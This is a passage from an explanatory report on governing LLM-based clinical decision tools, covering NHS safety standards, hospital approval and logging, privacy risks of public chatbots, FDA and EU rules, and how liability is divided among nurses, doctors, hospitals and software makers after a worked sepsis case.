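The NHS in England also has two clinical safety standards, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 is for the organization that makes the software, and DCB0160 is for the organization that puts it into use. Each organization must appoint a registered clinician with suitable training as its clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should work from the current text.

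Both organizations might log the same hazard, such as "the analysis leaves out a symptom the patient described in free text". The maker could respond by changing the prompt and showing the patient's own words beside the summary. The hospital would have to check that nurses can see those words on their screens and have time to read them. It might also find hazards that the maker couldn't have known about, such as a ward where nobody reads the analyses at weekends.

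### What the hospital adds

Device rules leave most of the day-to-day arrangements to the hospital. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on AI. It covers governance, privacy, training, checks for bias, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems, but following it doesn't show that a particular model works.

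For the clinic with 400 patients, the hospital's approval could fit on one page.

| Decision | What the approval might specify |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Weekly forms from adults having chemotherapy, with no messages sent directly to patients |
| Named reviewers | Four oncology nurses who can open the original forms, and a doctor who answers their questions |
| Training | Practice on invented patients, including some whose analysis leaves out a symptom |
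| Logs | The form, the model and prompt versions, the output, the nurse's decision and the time |
| Incidents | One contact who receives every report the same day and informs the supplier, and the regulator where necessary |
| Switching off | Any nurse in charge may stop the system, after which staff read all 400 forms |

The approved use is the limit staff can most easily exceed. For example, a nurse might start running immunotherapy patients' forms through the system because it worked well for other patients, even though the approval doesn't cover this use. The software should block those forms if possible, since a busy nurse may not remember the limit.

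A hospital that builds its own tool on a general LLM may take on the maker's duties as well as the user's. Under the AI Act, an organization that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose counts as its provider. In England, a hospital that develops its own software must meet both DCB0129 and DCB0160.

### Pasting data into a public chatbot

Suppose a nurse with twenty forms to read and no approved tool pastes the throat cancer patient's four weekly forms into a free chatbot on her phone and asks what has changed. The answer could be excellent, since an approved product may run on the same model. But she has sent his medical information to a company that may have no agreement with the hospital and, depending on her settings, may keep the text or use it to train later models.

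In the United States, HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. A free public account doesn't come with one. In the EU and the UK, data protection law gives health data special protection, and the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it and a suitable contract with the supplier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposed changes to the EU's data protection law were still under negotiation in August 2026.

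Deleting a patient's name may not be enough to de-identify the data. HIPAA's checklist method also requires removing exact dates of care, so "radiotherapy started 3 March" would have to become "week 1". Free text is harder to clean because a patient describing a cough may also mention his employer, his village or his daughter's wedding.

The hospital also can't monitor chatbot use it doesn't know about. Nobody has tested the nurse's prompt, and her colleagues can't see the answer. If she misses the cough because the chatbot left it out, the patient's record won't show that she used one. Device law does little to help, because it mainly regulates what makers sell, not how clinicians use general-purpose products.

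A ban is necessary but may simply make staff hide what they do. A hospital could also provide a general LLM under a proper contract, which would deal with much of the privacy problem. It would still have to test the LLM on symptom forms before nurses relied on its analyses.

### Too weak or too slow

One complaint about these rules is that they accept weak review as a safeguard. The American condition concerns what the maker intends the professional to be able to do, so a product could meet it by showing its sources clearly, even if a clinic gave the nurse no time to read them. The FDA assumes in its examples that professionals have enough time and training, but the exemption doesn't depend on whether a particular clinic provides them. The AI Act comes closer to addressing this because it puts duties on the hospital, but those duties don't apply yet. Most doctors missed planted errors in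 Biro and colleagues' simulation, which suggests that the concern is justified.

The opposite complaint is that the rules keep useful tools from patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes critics who thought the 2022 guidance went beyond what Congress wrote and held back new products. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked the FDA what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias, and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. His question was fair and remains only partly answered, because the experiments published since then show clinicians following bad advice mostly in simulations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients'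 access to useful tools.

In the United States, the complaint about delay applies mainly to alerts and advice to patients, where mistakes are most dangerous. It is weaker for summaries, which can already be sold without FDA review. It is more persuasive in Europe, where even a fairly simple analysis may need review by a notified body.

The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports the idea. This could speed up access, but it would rely more on the clinics that use the product. If they didn't look for missed cases, patients would face the extra uncertainty without the monitoring meant to offset it. Regulators could make the exchange safer by requiring clinics to plant known errors among the recommendations and report how many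 their reviewers catch. This would test the review that is now largely taken for granted under the rules, and it wouldn't delay the product's sale.

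## Who answers for advice that was acted upon

A nurse can use an approved system as her hospital intended and still harm a patient by following its advice. When the patient asks who is responsible, the nurse, the hospital and the system's maker may each blame someone else. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which can mean at least four things.

- Responsibility for a task: the job a person had before anything went wrong, such as reading the evening's symptom forms.
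- The duty to explain: having to tell the patient, an employer or an inquiry what she decided and why.
- Moral blame: what a person deserves for acting badly, given what she knew or should have known and what she could have done.
- Legal liability: having to pay compensation because the law requires it.

Blame and legal liability can fall on different people. If a nurse forgets to read a form and the patient recovers anyway, the nurse has still done something wrong, but nobody is liable because there is no harm to compensate. A hospital is generally liable for its nurse's negligence at work even if its managers did everything they should.

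### A fever at home

Suppose a man had chemotherapy for lymphoma ten days ago. At nine in the evening he enters a temperature of 38.4 °C on his symptom form and writes that he feels shivery. Chemotherapy lowers the number of white blood cells, so a fever at this stage can be the first sign of an infection that becomes life-threatening within hours. Cancer clinics generally tell patients with such a fever to get urgent medical help, but the system recommends that he stay at home, take paracetamol and check his temperature again in the morning. The nurse on duty phones him with this advice. By morning he is in intensive care with sepsis.

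A senior doctor had approved the system eight months earlier, after it handled every fever correctly in a test on old forms. Three weeks before the man fell ill, the maker replaced the underlying model with a newer one without telling the hospital.

| | Task | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Decide what to tell the patient that evening | His temperature, the date of his chemotherapy and the danger of a fever | Sent him to hospital |
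| Doctor | Decide whether the system was fit for use | That the old model had passed the test, but not that the maker had replaced it | Required notice of changes and repeated the test |
| Maker | Check the new model before releasing it | That the model had changed, and possibly that it handled fevers worse | Tested it on fevers, warned hospitals or kept the old model |

All three have to explain what they did. The nurse is hard to excuse completely, because she had the facts she needed and could have sent the patient to hospital without anyone's permission. Automation bias and eight months of good advice make her mistake understandable, but most oncology nurses would know the advice was wrong.

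The doctor's approval was reasonable at the time, but it applied to a model that the system no longer used. How much blame the doctor deserves depends on whether a careful person in that position would have insisted on being told about changes. Only the maker knew about the new model, and it had the best chance of finding the fault before it affected a patient. The maker's mistake could also harm patients in every other hospital that uses the system.

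A small change in the facts can shift most of the blame. Suppose the nurse's screen had shown only "mild symptoms, routine follow-up" and she couldn't open the form. She would still have had the task and the duty to explain, but she would deserve little blame. The hospital that gave her that screen would deserve much more. Or suppose the maker had announced the new model by e-mail and the doctor had filed the message without rerunning the test. The doctor would deserve more of the blame and the maker less, though the maker would still be at fault if it had never tested the new model on a fever case.

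The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organization, proposes dividing accountability in a similar way. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarizes the AMA's October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Under the framework, health care providers should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework isn't binding, and its criteria can point to different people. In the fever case, the nurse had authority over that evening's advice, but the maker knew most about the risk.

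### What the patient would have to prove

The patient could claim that someone was negligent, that the product was defective, or both.

To prove negligence, he has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard expected of a reasonable person in that role, and harmed him as a result. The nurse clearly owed him a duty. A court would ask what a reasonable oncology nurse would have done, and "the system advised it" would be a poor defence if most such nurses would have sent him to hospital. It may be harder to prove that the advice caused the harm. If the infection was already so advanced at nine o'clock that he would have needed intensive care anyway, the nurse's mistake made no difference.

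The expected standard of care changes as medical practice does, and it may come to include the use of AI, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). A clinic could then face claims for failing to use a good system as well as for relying on a bad one.

The nurse would rarely pay the compensation herself, because her employer generally has to, but she could still lose her job or face an inquiry by her licensing body. The patient could also accuse the hospital of its own failings, such as never repeating the test.

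Under Europe's strict product liability rules, the patient doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong recommendation doesn't prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a language model to be right every time.

A comparison of the two models would be much better evidence. If the old model sent 39 of 40 feverish chemotherapy patients to hospital and the new one sent only 31, the patient could argue strongly that the change had made the product less safe. But his lawyers would need access to both models to run that comparison, and perhaps only the maker still has the old one.

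In Great Britain, a patient harmed by AI advice might not be able to sue the software's maker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) explains that the Act covers mainly tangible goods, so AI software doesn't readily count as a product. Medical Protection, a member-owned organization that supports doctors and other health professionals facing claims, expects patients who can't use the Act to bring negligence claims over the clinician's decision instead. Taxpayers ultimately pay for claims against the NHS, while clinicians in private practice rely on their own cover.

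### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has closed much of this gap. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that aren't part of a physical device. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern products already on the market by then.

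Several of the changes would help the patient with the fever. A company can be liable for a fault it introduces after the sale, for example through an unsafe update. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or its link to the harm, a court may presume either one, provided he shows it is at least likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its tests of the new model.

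Updates complicate the date rule, because the Directive's preamble treats a substantial modification through an update as a new release. A system that a hospital bought in 2025 could therefore fall under the new rules if the maker substantially changes its model in 2027, although a court would have to decide whether a particular change was substantial. The Directive can also make other organizations liable if they substantially modify a product. A hospital that rewrites a system's prompt or connects it to a different model should get legal advice on whether the change could make the hospital liable in this way.

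The Directive lets patients sue the maker, but they can still claim that the nurse was negligent.

The UK doesn't have to adopt the Directive, but Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 under the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then bring a strict liability claim against the system's maker, while a patient in Liverpool who received the same advice would probably have to sue the NHS for negligence. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability law, including how it should apply to AI.

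### "Ultimately responsible"

One view is that clinicians remain fully liable when they act on advice, because it is only advice. A speaker named Curtis told an AMA panel that doctors who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. Curtis also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing bodies, have also argued that doctors should remain accountable for their use of AI. In England, Pulse (2026), a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), cites NHS guidance that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI transcription tools.

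This position gives the patient an identifiable person to hold to account and that person a strong reason to check the advice. It is fair in the original fever case, in which the nurse had all the information she needed to reject the recommendation, but much less fair when her screen hides the temperature.

Taken literally, Curtis's phrase also overstates the law. A doctor isn't negligent just because the outcome was poor, since many patients do badly despite good care. The position is also of little help when software acts without a clinician's decision. KFF reports that the Federation convened a group in October 2026 to work on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

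### The liability sink

Medical Protection fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink", absorbing claims for faults in software they neither control nor fully understand. Its report is mainly about doctors, but New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* applies the warning to nurses too.

The report illustrates the danger with two hypothetical cases. In one, a 69-year-old woman taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, tells her GP practice that she has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. A dosing system wrongly recommends a higher dose, the GP follows the recommendation, and a week later she has a bleed that requires surgery and intensive care. In the other, an AI system misses an abnormality on a chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured by the clear result, misses it too, and six months later the patient learns that he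 has incurable lung cancer.

Medical Protection wants the maker to share liability in both cases, not to take all of it. That seems right, but the clinicians' shares might differ between the two. The GP knew about the woman's stomach illness, which can change how strongly warfarin acts, whereas the software may have received only her blood results. Like the nurse in the fever case, the GP therefore had some chance of catching the mistake. The radiologist had the X-ray itself and was looking for the kind of abnormality that the AI had missed.

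The warning is a prediction based on current law. Medical Protection points out that negligence claims can take years to arise, so nobody yet knows how many will involve AI or how courts will divide the blame. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports the people who would otherwise be sued.

Its interim advice is that AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations, until the law changes. This advice comes from a 2025 white paper that its foundation wrote with the University of York and others. In the fever case, a screen that showed only "38.4 °C, shivery, chemotherapy ten days ago" would have left the nurse to rely on her training, which would probably have been enough. But the clinic would lose any benefit from recommendations better than its nurses' own.

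### Dividing the duties

In the autumn of 2026, the AMA set out a position on liability that assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that use AI tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the tools' development and use is outside their control. It also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

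In November the AMA went further and called for new laws. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause. *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* (NewsBreak) adds that the protection would also cover doctors who choose not to use a tool or decline its recommendation.

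AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81% of surveyed doctors use AI at work. The respondents ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory steps that would build their trust in AI.

Which doctors the law would protect depends on what "as intended" means. If the intended use includes reviewing each recommendation, a doctor who approves one without reviewing it would lose the protection. If it doesn't, the law would protect a doctor who did no checking, which would remove a good reason to check.

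The two parts of the proposal could also combine to leave a patient with nobody to claim from. Suppose a doctor had handled the fever, used the system as intended and followed its advice, and the new model was wrong about this patient despite being better overall than the old one. The doctor would be protected, and the product might not be defective. The patient might then have a claim only if the hospital had done something wrong or had required the doctor to use the system. The AMA is seeking this protection for doctors, so it would not cover the nurse in the original case.

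### Makers, hospitals and patients

Software makers often use contracts to leave the final decision to clinicians. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case about a death after a heart screening test, in which the software's developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Medical Protection has complained about contracts in which AI providers limit or exclude their responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026).

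Such terms have a reasonable argument behind them. A maker can't examine the patient, choose how many nurses are on duty or stop a hospital from hiding the original forms. A maker that had to pay for every wrong recommendation might also make its model recommend hospital for almost everyone. But these reasons don't excuse a maker that replaces a model without telling its customers.

Some suppliers accept a larger share. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, holds makers accountable for safe design, testing and monitoring, hospitals for choosing and checking the tool, and clinicians for the final decision. Cognizant doubts that clinicians can fairly answer for hidden defects unless they can see how confident the system is. But showing the system's confidence helps only if it is accurate. A label reading "95% confident"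 beside the advice to stay at home would have made the nurse more likely to follow it.

AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its present approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals, according to Bettelheim, generally want developers to monitor performance because they find it hard to spot flaws inside a "black box". The hospitals' argument is only partly convincing. They can't inspect the model's internal workings, but a hospital with a set of old fever forms can rerun them each month and see whether the answers have got worse.

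Patients face the opposite problem, because they may see neither the model nor the hospital's tests. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, expects them to struggle to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused their poor outcome. The parties may also blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted liability. A man recovering from sepsis probably cares less about how liability is divided than about having someone he can claim from without first working that out.

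KFF cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a person did a final review. If hospitals respond by adding a signature without a proper review, patients will have someone to blame but little extra safety.

### How mock jurors judge

Few real verdicts exist, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 282 participants judged a radiologist accused of missing something on a scan. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the scan had been read once, compared with 53% when it had been read twice. If the participants were split evenly between the two versions, the 95% interval for the gap is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

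In an *NEJM AI* experiment that Axios covered on 23 November 2026, 72.9% of participants in one case and 78.7% in the other sided with the plaintiff when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. Fewer did so when they also learned the AI's error rate, presumably because it is easier to forgive a radiologist for overriding a system that is often wrong.

That is a good reason for a hospital to know its system's error rate, but the rate doesn't always justify an override. In the earlier plan for a clinic with 400 patients, about one alert in three was urgent. With that chance of an emergency, a nurse who dismissed an alert should have called the patient, although a juror who heard that two in three were false alarms might excuse her.

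The results of these radiology experiments are not verdicts, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another before they decide. In England, a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. Jurors might also expect more of a nurse than of a radiologist, because a nurse can phone the patient and ask more questions, while a radiologist looks at a fixed image. The experiments are still useful because they show how people assign blame when they know that the patient came to harm, as anyone judging a real case will.

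### Blame for following and for overriding

According to Medical Protection, a clinician who rejects good advice may face an allegation of negligence if the patient does badly, and one who follows bad advice may become the obvious target for a claim. The *NEJM AI* experiment supports the first point, at least for radiologists, and the fever case illustrates the second.

A nurse will usually find it easier to defend an unnecessary hospital visit than a missed infection, so she could protect herself by following every recommendation to send someone in and overriding most recommendations to keep someone at home. This would have saved the man with the fever, but it would fill the emergency department with people who didn't need to be there. Alerts may have had a similar effect in the ACCOMPLISH trial.

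The AMA's proposed protection would help doctors who decline advice, but not those who follow it. A hospital can help both by judging decisions on what the clinician could see at the time. For example, it might ask two other nurses to review the same form without telling them what happened to the patient. If both would also have kept him at home, the problem is probably the information or the training, and disciplining one nurse won't fix it.

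### When a nurse has the duty but not the power

Nurses are likely to read most of the symptom forms, but doctors and managers usually decide which system the nurses use. In the AMA's survey, 85% of doctors wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI, and nurses have at least as much reason to want one.

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They support this with a nurses' union survey and a magazine article, which can't show how common the problem is. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. She works a shift she had asked to have off, because all week she couldn't find anyone who could override the AI scheduling system. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for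 errors.

Advice about a fever is very different from a scheduling system, but it could leave a nurse just as stuck. Suppose the hospital's rules let the nurse in the fever case accept a recommendation herself but required a doctor's agreement to reject one, and the doctor on call didn't answer for an hour. She would have the task and the duty to explain, and her name would be on the decision, but the rules would have made it easier to accept a dangerous recommendation than to reject it. Whoever wrote the rules should take most of the blame for what followed.

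She would still have some responsibility. She could call an ambulance for a patient in obvious danger and argue about the rules afterwards. She could also report in writing that she can't reject advice safely at night. The hospital would then know about the problem before the next delay, and what it knew is one of the things the AMA's framework would use to assign accountability.

To give nurses real authority, a hospital would have to let them choose a more cautious option than the system advises without asking permission, such as sending a patient in or calling sooner. For a less cautious option, they would need a doctor who answers within minutes. KFF reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. A hospital could check whether its nurses have that independence by counting how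 often they reject a recommendation. If about 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the nurses have rejected none, they either aren't finding the errors or don't feel able to act on them.

### What to write down

A good record lets someone who wasn't there understand the decision. If the nurse had sent the man to hospital, her entry might have read:

"21:10. Form shows 38.4 °C and shivery, day 10 after chemotherapy. System (model version 5.1) advises staying at home. Not followed, because fever after chemotherapy needs urgent assessment. Phoned patient 21:14, no cough or rash, wife driving him to the emergency department now. Told Dr Evans 21:20."

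This entry takes about a minute to write and records what she saw, what the system recommended, what she did and why, and what the patient agreed to. "AI output reviewed and accepted" would record almost none of that, not even whether she had seen the temperature. If she had judged the form before seeing the recommendation, the entry should include that first judgement too.

The record should require the same amount of explanation whether a nurse follows the advice or rejects it. Many systems would require a reason only for disagreement, but that makes agreeing quicker, which gives a tired nurse with forty forms left an incentive to agree. If giving a reason on every form takes too long, the hospital could require one for every patient with a danger sign, such as a fever, whatever the system recommends.

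Staff should write the entry at the time and mark anything they add later, because once the nurse knows that the patient is in intensive care, she may honestly remember more doubts than she had. A record can also protect her unfairly, since anyone who has learned which phrases satisfy an inquiry can paste them into every entry. A reviewer should therefore compare a sample of entries with the original forms.

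Her entry doesn't show why the system changed its advice. To find that out, investigators need the doctor's approval and test results, the maker's notices of changes, and the exact input and output for that evening. A negligence claim can arrive years after the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed, so the hospital should keep the logs as long as it keeps the patient's notes. Its contract should also require the maker to keep each model it replaces, so that investigators can test whether the old one would have sent the man to hospital.
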